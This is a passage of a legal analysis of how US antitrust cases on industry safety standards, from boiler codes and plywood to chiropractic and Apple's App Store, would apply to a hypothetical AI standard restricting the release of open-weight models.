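Competitors can also misuse a sound standard by controlling how a committee interprets it. An example is *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), a U.S. Supreme Court case involving the society's boiler code, which 46 states had adopted by then. The code requires a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel before the water gets too low, because a boiler without enough water can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel entered with a version that waited briefly before cutting off the fuel, and in early 1971 it won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

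John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the society's subcommittee for that part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, drafted a letter asking whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed the letter. The society's staff passed it to Hardin, as they did with any such question, and he wrote the reply. He called the reply "unofficial", which let him avoid showing it to the rest of the subcommittee. A full-time employee of the society signed the reply without checking its accuracy.

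According to the reply, nobody could be sure that a device with a time delay would keep the water from falling to a dangerous level. This is wrong if the device starts its countdown early enough. Suppose the water falls one centimetre a minute and the device waits two minutes before cutting off the fuel. If the countdown begins when the water is three centimetres above the danger line, the fuel stops while the water is still one centimetre above it. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen nevertheless told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

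Hydrolevel heard about the reply from a former customer and demanded a correction. In June 1972 the society wrote that the code did not prohibit time delays, but added a warning about them that James had suggested. Customers remained wary. When the *Wall Street Journal* wrote about Hydrolevel's troubles in 1974, the society investigated and concluded that its officials had behaved properly. James's part in the original letter became public only in 1975, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. By the time the case came to trial, Hydrolevel had sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

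A jury found the society liable, and the Supreme Court upheld the result. The Court held the society responsible for what its officers did with the authority they appeared to have, even if they acted only for their employers and the society gained nothing. It reasoned that the society was in the best position to prevent people from abusing its reputation.

An AI standard would raise many questions like the one about time delays. For example, a cloud company might ask whether a downloadable model can satisfy a duty to monitor use, and an employee of a closed lab might help write the answer. The standards body could be liable for a slanted answer even if the standard itself was reasonable, so it would have a financial reason to keep that employee from helping.

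### Standards that survived

In *Structural Laminates, Inc. v. Douglas Fir Plywood Ass'n* (1966), the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon ruled against a manufacturer whose good product was excluded by an outdated standard. Structural Laminates made half-inch plywood from three thick sheets of wood, while most manufacturers used five thinner ones. The industry standard had clearly excluded the three-sheet version since 1948 because thick sheets were hard to glue. Better glues and methods had solved that problem by 1958, but the standard did not change until 1963, after Structural Laminates had gone out of business in November 1960.

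The Douglas Fir Plywood Association, whose members made between 82% and 89% of the country's softwood plywood, drafted the standard and persuaded the industry to support it. The US Department of Commerce then published it. The standard was not law, but most building codes required compliance, and plywood without a certificate sold for about $6 less per thousand square feet. Some members had large supplies of low-grade thin sheets that they could use only if builders kept buying five-sheet plywood.

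The judge accepted that the three-sheet plywood deserved a place in the standard. He still ruled for the association, because in 1958 the product had a bad reputation and only one mill was making it, with a dryer better suited to thick sheets than most mills' dryers. He would not assume that other mills could do as well. He also declined to attribute some members' commercial motives to the association as a whole. In his view, a mistake in writing or updating a standard does not create antitrust liability unless there is a bad purpose behind it.

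On appeal, the Ninth Circuit upheld the ruling in *Structural Laminates, Inc. v. Douglas Fir Plywood Association* (1968) but read it more narrowly, treating the lack of a bad purpose as one circumstance among several. The court was satisfied that the trial judge had not made evil intent a requirement. A standard adopted in good faith could therefore still be unlawful in principle if it was unreasonable in light of what was known at the time.

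In *Eliason Corporation v. National Sanitation Foundation* (Sixth Circuit, 1980), a maker of walk-in refrigerators objected to the foundation's testing programme and seal of approval, which made refrigerators without the seal harder to sell. Eliason's design failed because the foundation required rounded inside corners and steel without a zinc coating. The company never attacked the technical basis of the standard, and the court found good health reasons for both requirements. Nearly all the manufacturers in the programme had needed to change their designs, and Eliason's competitors did not control the foundation.

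Hovenkamp calls *Eliason* the leading decision on how standard setters must behave. The court said that a plaintiff in such a case must show either that it could not get approval because of discrimination, or that the conduct as a whole was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable". A footnote leaves some room to challenge a standard's scientific basis, because it accepts that a standard might be so unreasonable in content that it harmed competition overall, even if it made requirements more uniform.

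In *DM Research, Inc. v. College of American Pathologists* (1999), the First Circuit dismissed an antitrust challenge to a laboratory guideline even though it assumed that DM Research could prove the guideline was scientifically unjustified. DM Research sold bottled purified water to medical laboratories. The guideline, adopted by a standards committee, in effect required laboratories to purify their own water for certain tests, on the ground that purified water quickly loses its purity. The College of American Pathologists then used the guideline in accrediting laboratories.

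The judges could not see why the pathologists would join a conspiracy that made their own laboratories buy equipment. Two people who helped write the guideline had links to companies that made the equipment, but DM Research did not allege that these two had dominated the decision, lied, or bribed anyone. The court observed that plaintiffs who win such cases normally show that competitors deliberately distorted the standard and that it shut the plaintiffs out of the market.

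An excluded AI developer could explain the motive more easily, because the labs behind an AI standard sell products that compete with open-weight models, whereas the pathologists were buyers of water. The developer would still need facts showing that the labs had distorted the standard to protect those products.

In *Hobart-Mayfield, Inc. v. National Operating Committee on Standards for Athletic Equipment* (2022), the Sixth Circuit affirmed the dismissal of an antitrust suit involving football helmet safety. Mayfield made a helmet accessory meant to soften impacts. The committee certified helmets but did not let accessory makers apply for certification separately, and the helmet makers would not sell certified helmets with the accessory attached. According to A&O Shearman's *Sixth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Antitrust Lawsuit Against Football Helmet Manufacturers*, the court found a conspiracy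 implausible because the helmet makers refused out of concern for the safety of their own product. A start-up that fine-tunes another company's certified model could have the same trouble if a standards body certified only the original.

In *SD3 v. Black & Decker* (2015), the plaintiff wanted a stricter standard. SD3 owned SawStop, a technology that stops a table saw's blade on contact with skin, and accused the large saw makers of jointly refusing to license it and of manipulating safety standards. The Fourth Circuit let the joint-refusal claim proceed but upheld the dismissal of the claims about standards. A company can still sell an invention that a standard does not require, so an open-weight developer facing a ban would have a stronger complaint than SD3 had.

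### The evidence that has counted

The sponsors in these cases could all name a hazard, such as toxic smoke, exploding boilers or impure water, so courts give little credit for naming one. They care more about whether the hazard explains the particular requirement. Boiler explosions were a real danger, but they did not explain an objection to every time delay. Similarly, a fear that criminals will misuse downloaded copies explains a rule about downloads, but not a rule that developers may rent computers only from cloud services the sponsors own.

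Test results protect a standard's sponsors in court, but courts have not required sponsors to run tests. The plywood association tested a batch of Structural Laminates' panels in the summer of 1959, and every panel passed the test for peeling. The association recommended changing the standard only after 353 more tests in 1961 and 1962. The judge treated the lack of wider testing in 1958 as a reason to excuse the association, although it was better placed than anyone to do it. *DM Research* ended before either side had to produce test results.

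Equal treatment matters more, because proving discrimination is one of the two ways to win under *Eliason*. Eliason's competitors had also redesigned their refrigerators, which helped the foundation. A closed-weights rule might not count as discrimination, because its wording would be the same for everyone. The excluded developer would do better to show that the sponsors' own products pose the same hazard. Suppose a standard bans the release of any model that can help a beginner break into a hospital's network, but lets the sponsors sell the same help by subscription without checking what customers do with it. The sponsors would then have to explain why the standard bans a competitor's model but allows their own service, which poses the same danger.

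Even that kind of inconsistency may not show that a standard lacks a technical basis. The plywood standard already allowed thick sheets in other panels, including one that the association marketed under its own brand name, but the judge did not think this proved that thick sheets would work in three-sheet panels. He also noted that three-sheet plywood was 50% stronger than five-sheet plywood in one direction but that five-sheet plywood was 90% stronger in the other, so builders had to be more careful about which way the three-sheet panels faced. The sponsors of an AI standard could similarly point to a real difference between a service they can shut down and a file they cannot.

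Judges have tolerated slow responses to new evidence from sponsors. Structural Laminates complained to the association, the Department of Commerce, the Department of Justice and others, but the delay was still lawful. The National Sanitation Foundation's practice of revising its standards so that they did not exclude any product of adequate quality counted in its favour. A sponsor's response helps a plaintiff's case more when a competitor has shaped it, as James did with the society's warning about time delays.

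Courts have given the most weight to who controlled the decision. In both cases that plaintiffs won, a competitor controlled the vote or the wording. Eliason could not show that competitors controlled the foundation, and DM Research could not show that they dominated the committee. Industry control alone does not prove a violation, since the plywood producers largely controlled their standard and won, but it makes all the other evidence look worse. Allied's lawyer conceded that the company would have had no immunity if the association's rules had given steel makers a veto. Three founding labs that could block any rule would have much the same veto.

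Unfair procedure can be evidence of this kind of control. Because Hardin called his reply unofficial, nobody on the subcommittee could object to it. An AI standards body that published its drafts, accepted comments from open-weight developers and answered their technical objections would be harder to accuse of bias, though such procedures do not prove that a rule is right. Following inadequate procedures is no defence, because the Supreme Court said in *Allied Tube* that an association cannot make its members' anticompetitive conduct lawful just by adopting rules that fail to prevent it.

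Documents about motive are most useful when they show what someone did. An email in which an executive rewrites an evaluator's conclusions can decide the case. It is stronger evidence than an embarrassing email in which the executive only hopes that a standard will hurt open-weight models. Such documents can take years to appear. James's role became known only after four years, and the society's own investigation had missed it. A judge may also require specific facts before letting a plaintiff look for the documents, as happened to DM Research.

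### Why judges avoid engineering disputes

Every safety standard involves choices on which competent engineers can disagree, such as how long a pipe must resist fire or how many successful attacks on a model's safeguards are too many. If each excluded company could take such a choice to a jury and ask for triple damages, experts would be reluctant to write standards. For this reason, the First Circuit required more than a showing that a standard is disputable, noting that most standards involve "disputable judgment calls".

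In his dissent in *Allied Tube*, Justice Byron White warned that a company could argue honestly that a competitor's product was dangerous, win the vote, and then face a jury that had to decide whether the product was safe. The people who design, make and sell a product usually know it best. White feared that a standards body that excluded them from its decisions would lose the expertise that made its standards worth adopting.

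The majority replied that companies could still present accurate scientific evidence to an independent body. That works when such a body exists, but much of the expertise on the most powerful AI models is inside the labs that sell them. A body that barred the labs' employees from voting would still depend on them for information. Letting them testify while others voted would be a reasonable compromise, and the labs would have less conduct to defend in court.

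Deference also makes courts less likely to strike down a sound safety standard. People may die if a court strikes down a sound fire standard, while upholding an unnecessary one makes buyers pay more for conduit. A judge who is unsure about the science might therefore sensibly uphold the standard. The risks are less one-sided in AI, because an unnecessary restriction could deprive a hospital or a security researcher of a model that makes people safer.

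Under the same deference, an honest but mistaken standard will usually survive, even if it destroys a good product, because the plaintiff can prove neither manipulation nor an obviously unreasonable rule. Structural Laminates lost for this reason. An open-weight developer would too if independent experts overestimated the danger of its model and their error became clear two years later.

A court could still reject a standard that makes no sense. Suppose a standards body banned the open release of speech-transcription models because chatbots can give instructions for making weapons. A judge could see that the reason does not fit the product without resolving a scientific dispute. The *Eliason* footnote was probably meant to leave this kind of standard open to challenge. A rule limited to models that had shown dangerous abilities in tests would be much harder to challenge on its content.

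### When the science is unsettled

A court would probably ask whether the sponsors' view of the danger added by open weights was reasonable when they adopted the standard, rather than decide for itself how much danger open weights add. The judge in *Structural Laminates* took this approach. He thought that, given what people knew in 1963, it would have been reasonable to include the three-sheet plywood in 1958, but he judged the association by what it knew in 1958.

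This approach is hard on plaintiffs in AI cases because the evidence changes quickly. The association that wrote the National Electrical Code revised it every three years. An AI standard on the same schedule could be reasonable when adopted and out of date for most of the time it was in force. Under *Structural Laminates*, a developer would have no claim for that period if the sponsors were merely slow to revise it.

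A developer can make a standards body's slowness harder to excuse by sending it test results as soon as they are available, asking for a review and keeping the replies. Structural Laminates did much of this, but its evidence came mainly from one mill, and the judge doubted that other mills would get the same results. An open-weight developer has an advantage because any laboratory with enough computing power can download the model and repeat the tests. A standards body would find it difficult to dismiss consistent results from five independent laboratories as one company's experience.

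Sponsors can reply that waiting for certainty is risky, because nobody can recall a model once it is published. That reply combines a factual claim with a choice about how much risk to accept, and courts would probably be most reluctant to overrule the sponsors on the choice. They would have a stronger basis for asking whether the rule went further than the concern behind it. The concern about plastic conduit was high-rise fires, and the 1984 Code allowed the conduit in low buildings while continuing to exclude it from tall ones. A rule against publishing any AI model, however weak, would fit the known concerns about powerful models less closely than the 1984 Code fit the concern about high-rise fires.

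Scientific uncertainty does not excuse manipulating the standard-setting process. Scientists had real concerns about burning plastic in 1980, and Allied still lost before the jury. If the labs hid test results that favoured open-weight models or wrote the conclusions of a supposedly independent evaluator, they could not defend themselves by showing that other experts honestly shared their fears.

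### A sound standard with a bad motive

Suppose independent experts test several models and find that one gives real help with making a dangerous virus. They recommend that developers keep such models closed, and a standards body adopts the recommendation. An email later shows that a closed lab's chief executive supported the rule because it would ruin a competitor.

The rule would probably survive. Under the rule of reason, courts ultimately judge a restraint by its effect on competition. In *Chicago Board of Trade* (1918), the Supreme Court said that good intentions do not save a harmful restraint, but that knowing a party's intent can help courts interpret facts and predict consequences. The email would give a court reason to examine the experts' work more carefully, but if that work held up, the email would not change how dangerous the virus is.

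Courts have not completely settled whether a plaintiff can challenge a standard based on its purpose alone. In *DM Research* the First Circuit wrote that a body may limit its endorsement to those who meet its standard unless the standard is anticompetitive "in purpose or effect". Read literally, this would allow such a claim. But the court did not have to decide one, and a plaintiff would still have to show that the standard caused its losses.

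A plaintiff could lose on causation even if the sponsors behaved badly. If the 1980 meeting had rejected plastic conduit by 600 votes to 184, the conduit would still have lost by 370 to 184 without the steel makers' 230 recruits, and Indian Head would have struggled to blame its lost sales on the recruiting. Structural Laminates had a similar problem, because the judge found no proof that the association could have changed the standard before November 1960, even if it had started when the company asked.

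A case is harder to decide when manipulation makes it impossible to tell whether the standard is sound. If a lab secretly rewrites an evaluation, nobody may know what the evaluator would have concluded without interference. In *Allied Tube*, an expert panel had already approved plastic conduit, so the jury had good evidence of how an honest vote might have gone. An AI developer may have no such evidence. There is a strong argument that doubt created by the lab should count against it, but the jury instructions in *Allied Tube* required the plaintiff to prove net harm. A developer that expects a dispute would therefore benefit from getting an independent evaluation before the standards body votes.

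## Whether safety can justify a standard that excludes

A safety standard can be technically sound and still exclude a product that buyers want. Suppose openly released models help some criminals, and a rule requiring closed weights would prevent some of that harm but raise prices for companies with ordinary uses. The excluded developers could prove harm to buyers and the standard's sponsors could prove a safety benefit, so the outcome would depend on whether a court may consider that benefit at all.

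### Engineers and dentists

The National Society of Professional Engineers' canon of ethics prohibited competitive bids, and members refused to discuss prices until a customer had chosen an engineer. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would do inferior work and endanger the public. The trial judge thought it unnecessary to find out how likely that was, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) that the danger was no defence.

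Eight years later the Court heard a similar argument from dentists. Insurers in Indiana wanted to see patients' x-rays to check whether a cheaper treatment would do. The Indiana Federation of Dentists forbade its members to send them. It had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the dental specialists around the town of Anderson and about two-thirds of the dentists around Lafayette. The federation said x-rays alone are a poor basis for diagnosis, so insurers would refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed.

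In *F.T.C. v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court called this argument flawed "both legally and factually". The federation had no evidence that insurers' decisions had harmed anyone. Even with such evidence, its argument would have been that customers would make dangerous choices if they got the information they wanted, and the Court did not accept that as a reason to withhold the information.

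An excluded AI developer could build its case on these two decisions:

1. Under the rule of reason, a court asks whether a restraint promotes competition or suppresses it.
2. A closed-weights standard suppresses competition, because it removes a product that buyers would otherwise choose.
3. The sponsors' reason for removing the product is that buyers' free choices would have dangerous results.
4. Congress decided in the Sherman Act that competition is good for the country, and courts may not make exceptions where it looks dangerous.
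5. The sponsors' reason therefore cannot save the standard, even if it is true.

The fourth premise has good support. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a case about college athletes' pay, the Supreme Court cited the engineers' case when it refused to give a restraint special treatment for serving social goals other than competition. It said that anyone who wants an exemption on those grounds should ask Congress. One unnamed antitrust expert in a November 2026 U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey made the same point about AI, saying that the engineers' case arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. The expert feared that doing so would invite arguments based on many other social and economic goals.

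The third premise is easier to attack. The engineers' canon banned competitive bidding on simple and complicated projects, for novice and expert customers, without identifying any dangerous design. Most safety standards are more like a rule against bridges made of weak steel, which would have left engineers free to compete on price for sound bridges. The Court also allowed the society to seek permission for a narrower guideline against deceptively low bids.

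A closed-weights rule looks like the canon if it covers every model, even one that only translates restaurant menus, because it then applies regardless of danger. It looks more like the rule about steel if it covers only models that have failed a test for dangerous abilities, because developers can still compete to offer open models that pass.

The dentists' case is harder for sponsors to overcome. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that the federation could not decide for its customers that they did not need what they demanded. A hospital that wants a model's weights so that patient records never leave the building is asking for something as specific as an x-ray. A closed-weights standard would also go further than the dentists did, because it would restrict what other companies sell, while the dentists restricted only their own services.

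Showing that releasing a dangerous model is already illegal would not help a standard's sponsors much. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists*, the federation claimed that Indiana law did not allow insurers' lay employees to evaluate x-rays. The Supreme Court answered that competitors may not collude to prevent a practice just because it is unlawful. Private firms that carry out a state's policy get antitrust immunity only if the state actively supervises them.

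### Standards as information

Sponsors can also defend a standard on the ground that it improves competition, which requires no exception to antitrust law. In Leland's model, a standard that buyers trust can keep careful sellers in the market.

In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a dental association's advertising limits, which discouraged claims about quality that patients could not verify. The Court thought it plausible that such limits would help competition by preventing misleading claims. It did not decide whether they had, but held that the question needed a fuller analysis than the lower court had given it.

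A plausible theory still needs evidence. Chiropractors, who treat patients mainly by manipulating the spine, sued the American Medical Association (AMA) over its telling doctors that it was unethical to work with them. The AMA's economist testified that this boycott gave patients useful information by signaling that doctors and chiropractors were different. He had neither conducted nor read any study of whether patients were confused about the difference or understood the signal. In *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1990), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit found the theory "not unpersuasive in the abstract" but upheld the trial judge's decision to reject it as speculative.

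An AI standards body could produce better evidence than the AMA's economist did. It could ask 200 hospital purchasing managers which of two models is safer, after showing half of them the models' certificates. If 85% of the managers who saw the certificates chose correctly, compared with 52% of those who didn't, the body would have direct evidence that its standard informs buyers.

That evidence would support a certificate but not a ban. A buyer who knows which model is safer can avoid the other one or accept its risks for a lower price. To justify a ban, the sponsors would have to claim that informed buyers choose badly, and the Court rejected that claim in the dentists' case.

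### When the victim is not the customer

The information argument works best for hazards to the buyer, such as a model that leaks its owner's records. Many of the feared harms from open weights would fall on other people. Someone might download a model, retrain it and use it to attack a water company that has never bought any AI. The attacker knows what the model can do and wants it for that reason. A public warning that a model is good at breaking into networks could help him choose it.

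If an open model saves its users $30 million a year but its release adds $50 million a year in expected damage to outsiders, withdrawing it makes society $20 million a year better off, though AI buyers are $30 million worse off. If the expected damage were only $10 million, withdrawing the model would make society $20 million worse off. A court that considered only buyers would see the same $30 million loss in both cases, so it would condemn a standard that forced the withdrawal even when the withdrawal benefited society.

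The sponsors could try to show that buyers bear some of the damage. If hospitals and companies that use AI suffer $35 million of the $50 million, buyers as a group gain $5 million from the withdrawal. This seems the most promising way to bring the benefit into the market the court examines, though the sponsors would need decent estimates of who gets attacked. They could also argue that a disaster caused by one downloaded model would frighten customers away from all AI. A judge should want proof, such as contracts customers cancelled after an earlier incident, because a company in almost any industry could claim that a competitor's bad product hurts the whole industry's reputation.

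Courts have also not settled whether a benefit in one market can offset harm in another. In *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023), the Ninth Circuit found the Supreme Court's decisions on this unclear and did not resolve the issue. Even if courts did count benefits in other markets, that might not help the sponsors, because the protection a water company gets when it buys no AI is a benefit outside any market for AI products.

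Courts have been less strict than this about ordinary product standards. A rule about electrical conduit protects hotel guests and firefighters, who did not buy the conduit, and a boiler code protects bystanders. The Sixth Circuit accepted the health reasons for rounded corners in commercial refrigerators even though the people who might fall ill were mostly diners, not the restaurants that bought the refrigerators. Restaurants do benefit indirectly, because they have a commercial reason to care about their diners. Someone who downloads a model to misuse it has no such reason to care about the people a safety standard protects.

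These cases suggest that many judges would accept preventing harm to outsiders as a legitimate reason for an AI standard and would focus on whether the rule went too far. But no Supreme Court decision clearly requires this approach, and a judge who applied the engineers' case strictly might refuse to consider harm to outsiders at all.

### The four-part defence in *Wilk*

The AMA's campaign against chiropractors was much harsher than anything in the published plans for an AI standards body. In 1963 the association set up a Committee on Quackery, which later described its main mission as containing and ultimately eliminating chiropractic. In 1966 the AMA passed a resolution calling chiropractic an unscientific cult. This brought it under Principle 3 of the association's ethics, under which doctors should not associate professionally with anyone whose methods lacked a scientific basis. The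 body that accredited hospitals warned that a hospital would very probably lose its accreditation if it let chiropractors use its facilities.

Five chiropractors took the case to trial, and the jury found for the AMA. In *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983), the Seventh Circuit ordered a new trial because the instructions had let jurors weigh matters other than the effect on competition. But the court also created a defence, relying partly on Justice Harry Blackmun, who had agreed with the result in the engineers' case but wanted courts to remain free to consider some benefits other than increased competition.

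Under this defence, the chiropractors first had to prove that Principle 3 restricted competition, and the AMA then had to prove four things. In *Wilk v. American Medical Ass'n* (N.D. Ill. 1987), Judge Susan Getzendanner, sitting without a jury, found that the AMA had proved two of them.

| What the AMA had to prove | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| It was genuinely concerned about scientific method in the care of its members' own patients | Proved | It had attacked other unscientific treatments too |
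| The concern was objectively reasonable | Not proved | The committee had not followed up evidence that chiropractors treated some back injuries better than doctors did |
| The concern was its dominant motive | Proved | It also had economic motives, but patient care outweighed them |
| It could not have met the concern in a way that restricted competition less | Not proved | It had no evidence that public education had failed or would fail |

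Getzendanner did not decide whether chiropractic works. She noted that nobody had done the controlled study needed to find out, and she declined to rely on anecdotes. She issued an injunction, and the Seventh Circuit upheld her decision in 1990. By then the chiropractors were arguing that later Supreme Court decisions, including the dentists' case, had abolished the defence. The appeals judges agreed that those decisions might cast doubt on it but left it in place because the AMA had lost anyway.

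The defence would be of limited use to AI labs because it covered only doctors' concern for patients they had agreed to treat. The 1983 judges said that a general concern for the public's safety, "however genuine and well-informed", does not justify economic measures against a competitor. Fear of what strangers will do with downloaded models is that kind of general concern. A lab could use the reasoning to defend refusing to connect its own service to an uncertified model that might harm its customers, but not to defend keeping the model from everyone else.

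Another reason the judges allowed the defence was that medicine is a learned profession. LawAI's *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* cites Supreme Court opinions under which some professional self-regulation can get rule-of-reason treatment when similar conduct elsewhere would be unlawful per se. AI developers would first have to persuade a court that they belong to such a profession. Even under the rule of reason, the court might still not consider safety, because the engineers were a learned profession and lost.

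The *Wilk* retrial shows what might happen if a court accepted a safety defence and made the sponsors prove it. The AMA had to show that its concern was reasonable throughout the boycott, from 1966 to 1980, and its own witnesses testified that chiropractic had improved during that time. This test was much stricter than the one in *Structural Laminates*, where the plywood association could leave an outdated standard in place for years without liability. Under the *Wilk* test, the sponsors of an AI standard would have to keep checking the standard against new evidence.

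### Apple's closed system

Apple's security justification for its closed system helped it defeat the federal antitrust claims in *Epic Games v. Apple*. Apple let iPhone users install apps only through its own App Store, reviewed the apps first, and charged many developers a 30% commission on digital purchases. Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, wanted to open a competing store on the iPhone. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Apple on the federal claims even though it left in place a finding that the restrictions had substantial anticompetitive effects.

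Some people buy an iPhone because they want Apple to screen their apps, so Apple's restrictions helped the company compete with more open Android phones. Apple could therefore defend them without arguing that competition was dangerous. The judges reasoned that buyers could choose between a closed system with more security and an open one with lower prices.

In the Ninth Circuit, an alternative to a restriction must be virtually as effective as the restriction and must not cost significantly more. Epic proposed that Apple treat iPhone apps as it treats Mac apps, which developers can distribute themselves after Apple scans them for malicious code. But the trial judge had found that human reviewers catch frauds that an automated scan misses. The proposal failed even with human review added, because Epic had not shown how Apple would be paid.

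OpenAI could rely on this decision to defend screening the software that runs on its own service. But a joint rule about other companies' models would be like an agreement between Apple and Google that Android phones must be closed too. Apple's security would no longer set it apart, and buyers who wanted an open phone could not get one. Since Apple won largely because buyers still had that choice, an open-weight developer could cite the decision against the rule's sponsors.

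A cloud company that decided alone to host only tested models would be closer to Apple's position. It could argue that its customers like using a service that hosts only tested models, and that anyone who disagrees can use another cloud. This defence would be much weaker if the other large clouds had agreed to do the same.

### What an alternative has to achieve

In *Alston*, athletes challenged the National Collegiate Athletic Association's (NCAA) limits on what colleges could give them. The NCAA argued that fans value college sport partly because the players are amateurs. The trial judge accepted some of this argument, but found that colleges could offer more education-related benefits, such as graduate scholarships and paid internships, without driving fans away. She struck down the limits on those benefits and left other limits on pay in place. The Supreme Court upheld her decision unanimously.

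The Supreme Court also said in *Alston* that a business need not use the least restrictive means available, because a skilled lawyer can nearly always imagine a slightly milder rule. The plaintiff has the burden of showing that a substantially less restrictive rule would achieve the benefits the defendants have proved. The *Wilk* defence had put this burden on the AMA, which was the defendant.

An AI developer would therefore need a detailed proposal. It could ask a court to strike down only the overly restrictive part of a standard, as the trial judge did in *Alston*.

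### Testing a model before banning its release

The obvious alternative to a ban on open weights is a test for dangerous abilities. Suppose developers want to publish 40 powerful models a year, two of which are dangerous. A ban stops all 40. A test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 5% of harmless ones would let through about 36 harmless models a year, but it would miss a dangerous one about once every five years. With a stricter pass mark, the test might catch 98% of dangerous models and wrongly fail 25% of harmless ones. It would then let through 28 or 29 harmless models a year and miss a dangerous one about once every 25 years.

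Both versions are clearly less restrictive than a ban. Whether they are virtually as effective depends on how much harm a missed dangerous model would do. If each one causes $100 million in damage, the stricter test, which misses an average of one every 25 years, allows an average of $4 million in damage a year. If a missed model could help someone start an epidemic, the sponsors can reasonably say that even one in 25 years is too many. A test that examined a model only as released would also be a weak substitute for a ban, because users can retrain the model afterwards.

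The plaintiff should compare the test with what the ban actually achieves. If a foreign developer that ignores the standard publishes one of each year's two dangerous models anyway, the ban stops only one a year. The sponsors may also have to explain why they trust such tests when they release their own products. The test looks like the alternative most likely to succeed in court for models whose worst plausible harm is limited, and least likely to succeed for a model that might help someone cause mass deaths.

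### Sharing the cost of evaluations

If a standard requires expensive evaluations, developers could pool them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists shared computing for safety work as a useful form of cooperation between labs, partly because it would support smaller labs.

Suppose ten large labs each spend $6 million a year testing for the same dangerous abilities, or $60 million in total. A shared programme could test 50 models, ten from the large labs and 40 from small developers, for $40 million. An equal fee would be $800,000 per model, which many small developers could not pay. If the large labs instead paid $3.9 million each, small developers would pay $25,000 per model. Each large lab would still spend less than it does now, and the same test would apply to all 50 models.

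On those numbers, the shared-testing alternative is as effective as separate testing and costs everyone less. The real numbers could easily be worse, because the labs' tests may overlap less than the example assumes, and a shared test loses value if developers learn its contents and train their models to pass. If the large labs had to pay more than they do now, they would object that antitrust law rarely makes a company subsidise its competitors. Epic's failure to explain how Apple would be paid suggests that a developer should give the court a budget for the alternative. A developer could avoid the subsidy problem by asking only that the standards body accept results from any qualified laboratory.

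### Tiers based on revenue

A standard could replace its compute threshold with revenue tiers like those in the state laws, which exempt smaller companies from the most expensive duties. This works well for duties such as publishing a safety framework or paying for an annual audit of management, because the exempt companies may account for little of the industry's total risk and the duties would take up much of their budgets.

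However, a developer's revenue is a poor guide to what its model can do. A ten-person laboratory with no sales could publish a model that is good at designing toxins, and a rule that exempted the laboratory would miss the hazard that justified the standard. A court would probably reject revenue tiers as an alternative to tests for dangerous abilities.

A cheap screening test for everyone could solve much of this problem. If 100 small developers each need a $1 million evaluation, they spend $100 million. If each first pays $20,000 for screening and only five get a worrying result, they spend $2 million on screening and $5 million on full evaluations. They save 93%, and the standard still covers every model. This depends on a screening test good enough that the sponsors can't easily show that it lets dangerous models pass.

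### Disclosure in place of exclusion

A standards body could publish its findings about a model and let each buyer or host decide what to do. The AMA lost partly because it could not show that public education would have failed. For harms to buyers, disclosure should often work nearly as well as exclusion, and it lets a company use an imperfect model for unimportant work.

Disclosure works much less well against deliberate misuse, because people who intend misuse will ignore the warning. The sponsors of an AI standard could therefore answer the disclosure argument better than the AMA did. Publishing detailed findings can also be dangerous, so the standards body might have to share them only with hosts and security agencies.

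Disclosure to hosts could still replace a joint access rule in many cases. Suppose the standards body tells five cloud companies that a model failed part of its evaluation. Three decline to host it, one hosts it only for customers whose identity it has checked, and the fifth hosts it for everybody. Someone who wants to misuse the model can go to the fifth company, so disclosure protects outsiders less than a joint refusal would. But each company decided for itself, which avoids most of the antitrust problem, and ordinary customers can get the model. If the body can show that misusers would reliably find the fifth host, the plaintiff may need to propose identity checks at all five instead.

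### Current opinion on safety cooperation

Most scholars who have written about AI safety cooperation since late 2025 think existing law leaves room for it. They have paid more attention to labs that restrict themselves than to standards that restrict outsiders.

Hovenkamp, writing in September 2026, distinguishes a bare agreement to hold back innovation from a properly constructed standards organisation. He does not trust competitors with a bare agreement, because they would choose the most profitable amount of innovation for themselves, almost certainly much less than the public needs. Courts have generally not supported such agreements, though he allows that a sufficiently powerful threat might change that. He prefers a standards organisation to legislation, which he considers too political and too slow.

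He also thinks that members of such a body may agree not to deploy or use a product that it has identified as unsafe. Such an agreement would give sponsors considerable power if the members included the main cloud companies. His position is reasonable only if the body identifies unsafe products fairly, and he accepts that antitrust law limits discriminatory or improper exclusion.

Felstead reaches a similar view of most cooperation. He thinks courts would probably uphold joint testing and the sharing of incident reports under the rule of reason, but that an agreement to pause development risks per se condemnation as a limit on output. He considers a pause agreement in which each lab hires the same outside auditor and all of them pause if any lab's model fails. He thinks the labs would have a better case for the rule of reason if the auditor were independent and used objective tests that left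 no room for discretion. An open-weight standard would benefit from the same design, because a published test, rather than a vote by competitors, would determine which models developers may release.

In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, published by Lawfare, Felstead (2026) suggests ways Congress could reduce legal uncertainty. It could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees the rule of reason for certain joint research and standards work, so that it also covers pauses tied to a specific danger. It could also copy the antitrust exemption in a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. Felstead wants any permission for pauses to be transparent, limited in time and open to review. Those limits are sensible when labs restrict their own output, but Congress would also need to specify that the exemption does not cover restrictions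 on companies outside the agreement.

Nearly all the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey opposed a formal antitrust exemption for AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Some thought the rule of reason could already deal with legitimate cooperation, and one warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". The most common position was that official guidance would help. The experts' reasons are more useful than the survey's measure of opinion, since the Chamber chose the experts and did not report how many answered.

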